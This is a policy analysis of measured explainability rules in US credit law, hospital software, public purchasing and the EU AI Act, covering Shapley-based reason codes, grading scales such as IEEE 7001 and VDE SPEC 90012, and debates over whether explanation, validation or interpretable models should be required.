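# Measured explainability requirements in credit, medicine and public purchasing, and what they suggest for frontier AI

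## What explainability rules ask for and where numbers enter

Explainability requirements are rules that require the makers or users of automated systems to give reasons for the systems' outputs or information about how the systems work. American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Newer rules cover hospital software and the systems that governments buy, and the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to risk, imposes a broad set of duties. Some of these rules contain a number, such as a count of reasons or a points total, but very few put a number on the quality of the explanation itself. This gap bears on whether developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) should have to produce evidence about what goes on inside their models.

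What counts as an explanation depends on who needs it. Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a law firm's guide, gives the example of a bank's letter telling a mortgage applicant that they were turned down because their credit score was low and their debts were high relative to their income. The applicant wants the reasons for that one decision, partly to know what to fix and partly to spot a mistake. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, judges an explanation by whether it lets people challenge the decision (*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026).

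A hospital has different needs when it buys a sepsis alert, software that monitors patients' records and warns staff when someone may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Before signing, the hospital wants to know which patients the vendor tested it on, how many cases it misses and how often it raises a false alarm. Once the alert is running, the nurse at the bedside wants to know why it has flagged this patient, and may have only a minute for the answer. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, describes the same time pressure in stroke imaging, where a full explanation covering every image region would delay treatment, so organisations often choose a quicker, narrower one.

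A government agency buying a language model, a system that generates text, may have no decision to explain at the time of purchase, since staff will use the model for letters, summaries and searches that nobody has listed yet. The agency can still ask what the model is for, how the developer tested it and where it fails. The preamble to the AI Act describes roughly this need for high-risk systems. According to *Recital 72*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, users should be able to understand how a system works and judge its strengths and limitations. If an official later uses the model to help decide a benefit claim, the claimant will also want reasons, which the purchase file won't contain.

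### Explanation, disclosure and interpretability

An *explanation of an output* gives the reasons for one result, and *explainability* is how far someone can state those reasons to a given person. The refused applicant and the nurse want an explanation of this kind. A *transparency disclosure* describes how a developer built and tested a system and how the developer expects people to use it. The hospital's purchasing office and the agency mostly want this information. *Interpretability* is how far people can understand the system's internal workings. For frontier AI, the word usually refers to the study of a neural network's internal computations, such as the search for "circuits", small sets of connections that researchers think produce a particular behaviour.

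Any one of these can exist without the others. A vendor can publish pages about its training data without knowing why an alert flagged a particular patient. A researcher who has traced a circuit in the model may still have no explanation to give that patient.

Sources define these terms differently. Ramachandram and colleagues use "interpretability" for how a model functions internally and "explainability" for why it made a particular decision, which is close to the usage above. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, uses "explicability" instead of "explainability" to mean showing one's working, and reserves "transparency" for being open to inspection. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), defines transparency in its guide to the AI Act as the quality of a system that everyone who builds or uses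 it can fully interpret and understand, which combines nearly all of these ideas in one term. Two rules that require "transparency" may therefore require quite different documents.

### Where an explanation comes from

Some models are simple enough for a person to follow the calculation directly. Engineers call them glass-box or white-box models, though *interpretable by construction* is more exact. Decision trees and linear regressions are the standard examples. With a small decision tree, the explanation of a refusal is just the path the application took.

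More complicated models usually need a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method computes after the model produces its output, without changing the model. AESIA describes one version, in which an algorithm feeds inputs to a black-box system, records the outputs and builds a simpler system that behaves similarly. People then examine the simpler system instead of the original, and AESIA concedes that this doesn't provide 100% transparency.

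Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, observe that infinitely many explanations are consistent with any one decision, but only one matches the process that produced it. They call an explanation drawn from that process "introspective" and one made from outside it a "post-hoc rationalisation", and they warn that the person receiving an explanation may be unable to tell which kind it is. In their view, a plausible explanation may be enough for somebody puzzled by a service robot, but an accident investigator or a compliance officer needs the true one. A printout of every weight in a neural network is technically introspective, but nobody could use it, so access to the decision process is not enough.

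The technical name for the match between an explanation and what the model computes is *faithfulness*.

### The Shapley value

SHAP, a post-hoc method based on Shapley values, is very common in credit and compliance work. Raconteur's *Beyond the Black Box* reports that it is becoming a standard part of companies' software, alongside LIME, a rival that builds a simple local model to explain individual predictions.

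The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the members. Applied to a model, it divides the output among the inputs. The calculation starts with every input at its *baseline*, the reference case or population used for comparison. The inputs are then switched one at a time to the applicant's real values, and the change in output is recorded at each switch. Because the change can depend on the order of switching, this is repeated for every possible order. An input's Shapley value is the average change from switching it, across all the orders. The values add up to the difference between this applicant's output and the baseline output.

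In an additive model the output is a plain sum of points, one amount per factor, as in a traditional credit scorecard. Switching a factor then moves the total by the same amount whatever the order, so the averaging makes no difference and only a subtraction remains:

Shapley value of factor *i* = points the applicant scored on factor *i* − baseline average of the points for factor *i*

Suppose an applicant scores 20 points for length of credit history, 35 for debt and 60 for income, while the average applicant scores 50, 45 and 55. Measured against that average, the applicant's Shapley values are −30, −10 and +5. They sum to −35, the difference between the applicant's total of 115 and the average total of 150. Credit history looks like the main reason for the refusal. If the baseline is instead applicants who only just passed, with average scores of 30, 50 and 50, the values become −10, −15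 and +10. Debt now looks like the main reason, although the model and the application have not changed.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the American rule about credit refusals, describes the same subtraction as one way for lenders to select reasons. It accepts either kind of baseline and doesn't mention Shapley.

When factors interact, the way points are divided between them is a matter of convention. For example, a model might add 10 points only for applicants who have both a steady job and a clean payment record. If the baseline applicant has neither, whichever factor is added second gets all 10 points, so averaging over both orders gives each factor 5. This is a fair split under a stated rule, but it doesn't describe how the model works, because no step in the model's calculation adds 5 points for either factor.

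### Counts, scores and metrics

Numbers enter explainability rules in different places, and much confusion comes from treating them alike.

A *count requirement* sets how many reasons or items someone must disclose. Under American credit law, the CFPB notes, a lender that used a credit score to refuse an applicant must disclose up to four key factors that hurt the score, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them. The regulation sets no number for the lender's own reasons for refusal, though its commentary advises that disclosing more than four is unlikely to help. A US rule for hospital software listed 31 items to disclose. A count is easy to check, but it doesn't show whether the reasons or items are any good.

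A *score requirement* turns questionnaire answers into points and bases duties on the total. Canada's federal departments complete one such questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, for an automated decision system. The points place the system at one of four impact levels, and that level determines the department's duties to the public, including what it must explain. The total measures the project's risk, not the quality of the explanations people eventually get.

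A *metric requirement* would set a threshold on a measured property of the explanation, such as its faithfulness. No binding example appears to exist in credit, medicine or public purchasing, though there are so many technical standards that one could have escaped notice. The People's Bank of China's *Evaluation specification of artificial intelligence algorithm in financial application* (2021), for instance, is a standard for evaluating financial algorithms, but it is only recommended, so lenders need not follow it unless another rule or a contract requires them to.

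*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) proposes such a threshold for interpretability evidence under the AI Act. The test repeats the same analysis of the same model under many defensible settings, converts each result into the statement a company would file, and measures the share of analyses that yield the most common statement. If the tolerance is 20%, that share must be at least 80% for the evidence to be fit to file. For GPT-2 small, an early and very small language model, the share was 41.1% on one grammatical task. The proposal has no legal force, and a result from one small model is weak evidence about others, but the proposal does have the form of a metric requirement, with a measured quantity, a threshold and a verdict.

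For credit, *Should we trust the credit decisions provided by machine learning models* describes another possible test. The researchers generated artificial loan data in which they set the importance of each variable, then checked whether explanation methods recovered it. Real loan data never provides a true answer to compare against. The test doesn't quite measure faithfulness, because if a model has learned the wrong pattern from the data, a perfectly faithful explanation of that model would fail.

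Documents about explanation also call for accuracy figures, but these don't measure explainability. ETSI's specification requires designers to publish the accuracy they expect of a system and recommends giving it as precision (the share of the system's positive calls that are right) and recall (the share of real cases it finds). In its example, a program shown twelve dogs and ten cats labels eight animals as dogs, five of them correctly. Precision is 5/8 and recall is 5/12. Both figures are useful, but readers can't learn from them why the program labeled three cats as dogs. AESIA's guide recommends minimum acceptable values for a system's metrics, below which the user should retrain the system or even stop it, but these metrics cover accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, not explainability.

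Ramachandram and colleagues write that most regulatory documents don't specify how to evaluate explainability, which metrics to use or how to report the results. They suspect this is because applications vary so much that each may need its own criteria. Their claim is a judgment from a white paper, not a systematic count of laws, but the AI Act supports it.

### The EU AI Act as a duty without a number

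The Act places duties on *providers*, who develop a system or have it developed and put it on the market, and on *deployers*, who use it in their work. The European Commission's *Article 13*, in its July 2026 wording, requires the provider of a high-risk system to make its operation "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. For explanation, they need only describe, "where applicable", the system's capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The article sets no minimum for either, and it requires a figure only for accuracy.

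Providers must also keep technical documentation for the authorities. Point 2 of the European Commission's *Annex IV* requires this documentation to describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms, assess the technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs, and give the metrics used to measure accuracy, robustness and compliance with other relevant requirements in the same part of the Act. Article 13 belongs to that part, so a provider that measured its explanations could report the result in this documentation. The annex does not specify a measure of explanations or set a pass mark.

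The European Commission's *Article 86* gives a right to people who face a decision with legal or similarly significant effects and consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, except critical infrastructure, and does not apply where other EU law already provides it or where the law makes an exception. A refused borrower would qualify, because the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring that denies people loans among the high-risk uses. A patient would not qualify if the hospital's alert is high-risk only as part of a regulated medical product, because such products come under Annex I.

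Most of this does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date for Annex III systems, which include credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The start date for high-risk AI inside regulated products is 2 August 2028. The 2027 and 2028 dates apply to the transparency article, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*. The start date for Article 86, which is in a different chapter, is less clear.

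### How a requirement comes to bind

Law is the most direct way to require explanations. A legislature or regulator imposes the duty on everyone within its scope. Lenders, for example, must give reasons for refusing credit or face enforcement.

Certification relies on technical standards. A provider that conforms to a harmonised standard, one that the EU has requested and published in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't must prove compliance another way. If a numerical test for explanations ever enters European practice, a harmonised standard is a likely route. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one standard had appeared,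 on quality management. AESIA's December 2025 guide names a draft standard on logging, transparency and human oversight that was still in development.

A hospital or agency can require explainability in a purchase contract without waiting for a statute or a standards committee. The contract can specify a particular test and pass mark, and the buyer can refuse to pay if the product falls short. Buyers can borrow from existing documents such as the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), which covers methods for evaluating explainability. But a contract binds only one seller to one buyer, and a small hospital may have no leverage over a large vendor.

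### What vendors can do about it

Vendors facing any of these demands have four broad options. *Redesign* means changing the model. AESIA's guide recommends the simplest model that does the job, and in both its worked examples, a system for granting family aid and an insulin pump, it chooses decision trees and linear regression over neural networks. *Added explanation* means keeping the model and attaching a tool such as SHAP. *Paper compliance* means supplying only documents, and there is plenty of scope for it, since AESIA lists 32 that providers and deployers might produce, from user manuals to risk plans. *Avoidance* means staying outside the rule, for example by selling the product for a use its definitions don't cover.

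*Gaming* is distinct from these but can accompany any of them except avoidance. It means improving the measured figure without improving what the figure is meant to measure. A lender could fill its quota of reasons with vague ones. A department could slant its questionnaire answers until the total drops below the next level. Metrics can be gamed too. Mahale notes that earlier researchers inflated two common faithfulness scores without changing either the predictions or the explanations.

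Proving that a vendor has gamed a rule requires both the figure it reported and an independent check of the explanation behind that figure. Rules that count reasons or documents produce many reported figures but hardly ever an independent check, so a lack of proven gaming in those fields would be weak evidence that nobody does it.

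## Four positions on measuring explainability and the points on which they differ

People disagree about whether rules should put a number on the quality of an explanation. Many engineers who write technical standards want measurable requirements. Some researchers and regulators would rather state a principle and leave the method open. Several critics in medicine would require proof that a system works instead of explanations. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin distrusts explanation tools as much as those critics do, but she wants models that people can understand without them.

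### Measurable requirements that buyers can enforce

Sebastian Hallensleben, who led the AI ethics project at VDE, Germany's association for electrical engineering, wants to make ethics measurable and enforceable. Hallensleben sees standards as the way to do this, because writing one forces the interested parties to agree on something specific enough to use. A contract clause that only calls for a "transparent" system gives the buyer little to enforce, because no one can show that the vendor has broken it.

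Michael Craige, founder of the company Precoh, makes the buyers' case for the 31-item American disclosure rule for hospital software in *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). He argues that the list was meant less for doctors at the bedside than for purchasing and compliance staff, who needed it to compare vendors and audit the models they had already bought. He says that if the government drops the list, each hospital will have to devise its own checks for every algorithm, which shifts the burden from the developer, who knows the model, to buyers who don't.

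*A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also calls for more quantifiable metrics and benchmarks. It covers two frameworks for assessing transparency and finds that both consist mainly of high-level questions.

The obvious objection is that transparency isn't a quantity. Two published scales are the best evidence that people can grade it anyway.

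IEEE 7001 is a voluntary standard from the IEEE, the international engineers' association. Winfield and colleagues (2021) describe the draft in *IEEE P7001*. It grades what a particular person can find out, because transparency is not a single physical property like energy consumption and, they admit, might at first seem impossible to measure. The standard has a separate scale, from 0 to 5, for each of five groups: end users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

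For end users, level 1 is accessible information about how the system works, such as a manual, and level 2 is interactive training material. At level 3 the user can get a brief explanation of what the system has just done, for example by asking a care robot "why did you do that?" At level 4 the user can also find out what the system would do in a given situation, such as how the robot would respond if its owner fell over. Level 5 is a continuous explanation that adapts to the user. For accident investigators, level 1 is a simple recording device, and by level 4 the device must log the reasons for the system's high-level decisions.

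An assessor assigns a level by checking whether the required feature is demonstrably present. The draft defines transparency as honest information, so a false explanation shouldn't count, but the assessor doesn't measure how well an explanation matches the system's workings. Compliance is also very easy, since a system only has to reach level 1 for any one group, and Winfield and colleagues expect practically every robot on sale to come with a manual. They accept that the bare claim "compliant with P7001" would mislead, and want vendors to publish all five levels instead. A separate ethical risk assessment determines how high each level should be.

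VDE SPEC 90012, published in April 2022, uses letters. Hallensleben told VDE (2022) that the model was the A-to-G energy label on household appliances, which is the very comparison that Winfield and colleagues found so awkward. A fridge gets its grade from a meter reading. An AI system gets its explainability grade when someone picks the best fit from seven descriptions, which Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022), in *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, set out roughly as follows:

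| Grade | Points | Explainability on offer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | An interface shows how the system decides, and people can follow its whole logic |
| B | 1 | The same interface, but people can follow only the reasons for a single output |
| C | 2 | The interface shows the most relevant inputs and, roughly, how they interact |
| D | 3 | Only experts can interpret the system, and only after the fact |
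| E | 4 | Experts must first adapt the method to the particular model and use |
| F | 5 | People can understand the model only in theory |
| G | 6 | Nobody knows a way to interpret it |

The points are then averaged twice, with halves rounded up. The first average combines explainability with three related indicators into a score for "intelligibility". The second combines that score with three others, for data records, system records and outside access, into the overall transparency grade.

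Averaging the scores can hide a serious failure. Suppose a product has perfect records and full outside access, but its vendor can't explain its outputs at all, so it gets a G for intelligibility. Its four scores are 0, 0, 0 and 6. The average is 1.5, which rounds to 2, giving the product a C for transparency. Within a single score, the scheme allows "negative anchors", indicators on which a G overrides all the others, but it has none for the overall grade, so a buyer would need to look at the separate scores to see the problem.

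The specification sets no minimum grade, but companies and governments can set their own. An agency could, for example, refuse any product graded below B for explainability. This would be closer to a metric requirement than most existing rules are, but the grade reflects the kind of explanation available and does not measure how faithful it is. A product with a SHAP display might well get a C even if the display did not match how the model actually works.

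It also matters who writes the descriptions. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023), a paper on explanation tools and the EU's AI Act, warns that industry's influence in standards bodies is likely to favour transparency that serves compliance over transparency that gives users power. The expert group behind VDE SPEC 90012 drew heavily on BASF, SAP and Siemens, alongside several universities. It had few obvious representatives of the people who receive explanations, though that doesn't make the grades wrong.

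### Who uses the scales

There is little evidence of uptake. For *Mind The Gap*, Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) surveyed 40 people who design or build algorithmic systems and interviewed 22 of them about IEEE 7001. Each interviewee considered one of the standard's first three user levels in one of its scenarios, either a lender's credit scoring or a video site's content moderation. Four thought the level appropriate, eleven thought so only under certain conditions, and seven did not. Eighteen used no standards when designing the parts of a system that users see.

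One engineer, asked about level 1, tried to decide whether a designer could answer yes or no to having provided "accessible information", and concluded, "Nope, can't answer that question." This is a problem for a standard that promises testable levels. The sample was small and skewed towards French start-ups, and the interviews took place in late 2021, before the final standard came out, so they can't show how many firms use it now. But they do suggest that a level its drafters find clear can still be too vague for the people who have to implement it.

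VDE SPEC 90012 has had more success among other standard-writers. The IEEE Standards Association (2024) announced that it had combined the specification with two other schemes, including its own CertifAIEd programme, into a joint specification with graded results. It counted 167 authorised CertifAIEd assessors in 28 countries. MISSION KI, a project backed by the German government, drew on the joint specification to develop a voluntary quality standard. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) presents this standard and its online testing portal. The standard's stated benefits include giving public buyers uniform criteria for comparing products. However, it covers only systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold, so it leaves out the uses where explanations matter most.

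Products with grades are much harder to find than grading schemes. VDE's *When Does Artificial Intelligence Earn Trust* still offers the specification free of charge but names no graded product. CertifAIEd has certified at least one product, the customs software DEXTER IDP, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd Product Certification*. PresseBox reports that the assessment took about a year and was the testing company TÜV SÜD's first AI assessment on ethical criteria. The scales show that engineers can write grades for transparency, but not yet that buyers use those grades or that a better grade means a better explanation.

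### Principles, with the method left open

People who prefer principles think a fixed list will be wrong for many of the systems it covers and will get more wrong with time. Winfield and colleagues, who drafted IEEE 7001, write that the field is so young that they found it hard to say what was practical to require at the time, let alone over the life of the standard. They set the higher levels beyond the technology of the day and assumed that someone would revise the text when necessary. IEEE (2021) lists the standard as active and without amendments, although it predates the current generation of general-purpose AI models. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* also raises the question of whether a vendor that updates its explanation tool must have the whole system certified again.

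The other complaint is about the burden of paperwork. According to Craige, the American health officials who proposed withdrawing the hospital software rule object to the disclosures on this ground and also point to a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit. Ramachandram and colleagues don't share that hostility to requirements, but they want flexible rules because the need for interpretability varies so much between fields. They also want standardised tests of whether people can use the explanations, so they partly agree with the measurers.

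The best evidence for this position comes from a project at Geneva University Hospitals. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) argue that no fixed checklist can settle how much transparency people need, and that hospitals should ask them. They ran six workshops with a panel of 31 health professionals, patients, carers, students and other staff. The panel chose 20 indicators of transparency and rated the minimum they would need on each before accepting AI in five situations, from a public chatbot about symptoms to a tool that recommends treatment.

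The minimum rose steadily with the perceived risk of the use, so a single threshold for "medical AI" would have been too strict for the chatbot or too lax for the treatment tool. The indicator most often considered critical, by 84% of people, was human review of automated decisions, which isn't an explanation. A briefing of up to 20 minutes on explanation methods and their limits barely changed the ratings. These results come from one self-selected panel at one hospital, and the researchers present them as a demonstration of the method, not an estimate of what people in general want.

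Bjelogrlic and colleagues oppose fixed checklists, yet their project ended up with numbers on a scale of 1 to 10. They object to one distant body choosing the numbers for everybody. But local thresholds bring back the problem Craige describes. Six workshops are a lot to ask of a small hospital, and a vendor with a hundred customers could face a hundred sets of demands.

Open-ended duties can be hard on vendors as well. Developers may interpret the AI Act's transparency duties for themselves, as *Bridging the Transparency Gap* points out, but they bear the risk of misreading the law. A cautious company might prefer a numerical requirement, even one it disliked, because it could be surer of meeting it than of meeting a broad principle.

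### Proof of performance instead of explanation

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential case against explanation requirements in 2019, based on medical practice. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without a settled account of its mechanism, because they have evidence that these drugs help. London thinks regulators should treat diagnostic models the same way and ask for careful validation of their accuracy, not for explanations that doctors often can't give for their own treatments.

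In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam added the technical objection that current explanation methods are unlikely to build justified trust or reveal bias when a doctor has to decide about one patient. Babic and colleagues (2021) directed their criticism at regulation in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. Many of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared use black-box models. For now, requiring an explanation of such a device means requiring a post-hoc one, produced after the black box has made the decision. The doctor therefore gains what Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding", according to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. They liken the supposed benefit to fool's gold because the doctor probably gets a false impression of understanding the device better.

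Later medical writing mostly raises the same concerns. *To explain or not to explain* (2022) collects arguments that health workers care more about an accurate, validated system than about how it reached its output, and that they may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) still finds that post-hoc methods are unstable, disagree with one another and lack sufficient clinical validation.

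Ramachandram and colleagues offer a thought experiment in favor of explainability. It compares a diagnostic tool that errs 2% of the time and can't explain its conclusions with a doctor who errs 15% of the time and can. They say most people would hesitate to trust the tool. They may be right, but they report no survey, and people's hesitation wouldn't show that it was justified. Choosing the doctor means 13 more errors per hundred patients, so London's supporters could use the same example to argue for the tool.

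A better reply is that the comparison with drugs assumes somebody has run the trials, and Craige reports that fewer than 2% of FDA-cleared AI devices had support from randomised trials. Requiring proof of performance would therefore be stricter than present practice, and regulators who quote London while dropping disclosure rules would be applying only half of the argument unless they also required that proof.

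Performance figures are also averages, so a nurse can't use them to spot that somebody typed this patient's potassium level into the wrong box, but might spot it from a display of the main inputs. Accuracy on test data also isn't the same as benefit to patients, because a doctor has to notice the output, accept it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. A slightly less accurate model that the doctor can check could therefore produce better results, though trials would need to test this.

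The position is much weaker outside medicine. A refused borrower gains nothing from hearing that the lender's model is 94% accurate, because validation, however extensive, does not explain that particular refusal.

### Models that people can follow

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, agrees with Babic and colleagues that post-hoc explanations mislead, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful explanation of a black box would be the model itself, so nobody would need the black box. Any less faithful explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and readers can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

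Agreement on outputs isn't enough to show that an explanation is accurate. Rudin gives the example of models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most use age and criminal history and don't explicitly use race. Because race correlates with both, a separate explanation model could match the predictions fairly well with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". The rule would describe a pattern in the outputs but misdescribe how the model calculated them.

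For high-stakes decisions, then, Rudin wants models that are interpretable by construction. The main exhibit is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It needs more than 130 inputs. A machine-learning method called CORELS produced a rival with three rules:

- predict an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20;
- predict it if they are 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
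- predict it if they have more than three priors.

Rudin reports that the three-rule model and COMPAS are equally accurate. Users are also much less likely to make mistakes with the smaller model. Rudin notes that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of COMPAS forms will contain an error. With 130 independent entries, the figure is about 73%. A judge can also see at once that the three rules ignore the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

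Companies have little reason to offer the small model, because nobody would pay for each use of three rules that fit on an index card. Rudin thinks only policy can change this. VDE SPEC 90012 already contains one way to write such a policy. Under it, a vendor earns an A on another indicator by evaluating the alternatives, documenting the choice and using the most intelligible model that can do the task.

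The positions differ on whether simple models are less accurate. Rudin calls it a "myth" that models must trade accuracy for interpretability, and criticises a well-known chart of this trade-off from DARPA, the US defence research agency, for having no units on its axes and no data behind it. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms Rudin's team tried on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped the team far more, because it exposed errors in the data that they could then correct. Babic and colleagues, by contrast, say that the black box is typically the most accurate model. Ramachandram and colleagues express both views, showing a chart of the trade-off early in their paper and later remarking that interpretability and accuracy don't necessarily conflict.

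Much of this dispute is resolved by specifying the type of data. Rudin's claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful columns, such as income, age or number of late payments. Babic and colleagues have in mind images and genetic data, where a single input means nothing by itself and, as Rudin accepts, deep learning has brought major gains. Rudin also argues that designers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but that is a more modest claim than saying three rules can replace the model. Credit scoring mainly involves the first type of data and radiology the second. Even for structured data the evidence is uneven, because it may be that no model predicts rearrest well, which would make it easy to match COMPAS.

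### Five questions that divide them

**Can reasons be computed uniformly?** A measured requirement is enforceable only if two competent people would get the same reasons from the same model. For Shapley values, a rule would have to fix the baseline and how points are divided between interacting factors. Lenders have computed reasons under a legal duty for decades, so credit is the natural place to look for an answer.

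**Do vendors disclose more when items are counted?** Craige's argument holds only if they do and the extra disclosures are useful. If vendors respond with boilerplate, or would disclose just as much without a list, the officials who complain of paperwork have a valid complaint. Medicine allows a rough comparison, because device makers have largely chosen what to publish, while developers of certified hospital software were given a fixed list of 31 items.

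**Do the measures resist gaming?** The C grade for an unexplainable product shows that a scale can have a flaw before anyone tries to exploit it. Some measures are also easy to game. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* describes how researchers often assess explanations by asking users how much they trust the system, and a persuasive but false explanation would score well on that measure. If every available measure has this weakness, the case is stronger both for leaving the method open and for using models that need no separate explanation.

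**Do recipients benefit?** The answer depends largely on who the recipient is. Experiments in which explanations fail to help doctors would support Babic and colleagues, but they wouldn't count against Craige's claim that disclosure helps the purchasing office. Ploug and Holm (2025) argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate the interests of patients, a third group of recipients.

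Rudin's remedy has no obvious counterpart in frontier AI, since nobody has a short list of rules that does what a large language model does. Proving performance is also harder, because a general-purpose model has no single task on which to validate it. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) try to adapt Rudin's position by asking developers to build large models from sparse, separable parts that an auditor can trace, and they suggest that buyers require this in contracts. They concede that this would reduce capability somewhat and that methods for tracing a model's internal computations did not yet scale to frontier systems. They also warn of "explanation theater", in which a compelling story about a model's workings satisfies an auditor but then fails under scrutiny.

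## Credit decisions and the rule on computing reasons

American lenders were using formulas to work out the reasons for credit decisions long before machine learning was used in lending. Their experience is therefore the best available test of whether two competent people can get the same reasons from the same model. With a simple points scorecard they can, if they first agree whom to compare the applicant with. The law lets each lender choose that comparison, and newer models involve several more choices.

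### How lenders came to owe reasons

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. It re-enacted the law in 1976 and added race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The 1976 amendments also introduced the duty to give reasons. That duty had two purposes, according to the 1976 Senate report quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. It would discourage discrimination, because lenders would know they had to explain themselves, and it would tell refused applicants what was wrong, such as "their short residence in the area" or a recent change of job.

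The Federal Reserve Board wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B, until the CFPB took over in 2011. Scorecards made it hard to identify the reasons for a refusal, because an applicant who misses the cut-off has usually lost points on many factors, and no single one is the reason. In 1982 the Board issued an interpretation on how lenders should choose reasons from a scoring system, and in 1985 it issued an official commentary on the regulation.

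The duty covers more than refusals. Under the Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2003), a parallel version of the regulation, "adverse action" includes closing an account, worsening its terms and turning down a request for a higher limit. It doesn't include a counteroffer that the applicant accepts. Someone who asks for $20,000 and accepts an offer of $5,000 may therefore never learn why the lender wouldn't lend more.

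### What the reasons must look like

The commentary on Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve reproduces in its rulebook, advises lenders against giving more than four reasons, but it requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders also may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. These rules require the reasons to be faithful to the decision, but they don't specify how to measure faithfulness or how much is enough.

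Several smaller rules follow from this rule. If a lender scores the age of the applicant's car and that factor leads to a refusal, the letter must name it, even if the applicant can't see what the car has to do with repaying a loan. If a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the letter must name the bankruptcy. If an application passes the scorecard but a loan officer turns it down, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score is borderline and an officer then refuses the application, the letter must give reasons from both the scoring and the officer's review.

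However, the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Under the commentary, for example, a letter may give "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The Senate report's example was almost the same, but it included the word that showed which way the factor counted. An applicant can probably guess the direction for length of residence, but "number of accounts" is harder because a lender might dislike too many or too few.

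The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers information from outside the lender, mostly from credit bureaus, requires a second list: the four or five key factors behind a credit score. These factors explain the score, while the Regulation B reasons explain the refusal, and under the commentary a lender can't substitute one list for the other. If a bank refused someone because their income was too low for the loan, but also looked at a mediocre credit score, its letter would have to give income as the reason for the refusal and then list up to four factors that lowered the score, even if none of them led to the refusal.

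### Two lawful methods and two different letters

For scorecards, the commentary describes two ways to select reasons. Both identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average, where the average is taken over either applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing score or all applicants. A lender may also use any other method that gives "substantially similar" results to either of these.

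Take an invented applicant and a scorecard with four factors:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the cut-off | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 20 | 35 | −15 | 42 | −22 |
| Length of history | 30 | 38 | −8 | 55 | −25 |
| Recent inquiries | 15 | 28 | −13 | 30 | −15 |
| Income | 24 | 25 | −1 | 27 | −3 |
| Total | 89 | 126 | −37 | 154 | −65 |

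A lender that compares the applicant with people just above the cut-off will put card utilisation (the share of their card limits that people are using) first and inquiries (the records left when lenders check someone's file) second. A lender that compares the same applicant with everybody will put length of history first and utilisation second. Both lenders' letters are lawful and accurate, but if each gives two reasons, the first letter suggests that the applicant should pay down the cards and stop applying for credit, while the second suggests paying down the cards and waiting a few years.

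If the lenders give four reasons, their letters will list the same four factors, possibly in a different order, but only because the scorecard has no others. The lenders will also tell the applicant that income was a reason, even though the applicant scored only one point lower on it than people who barely passed.

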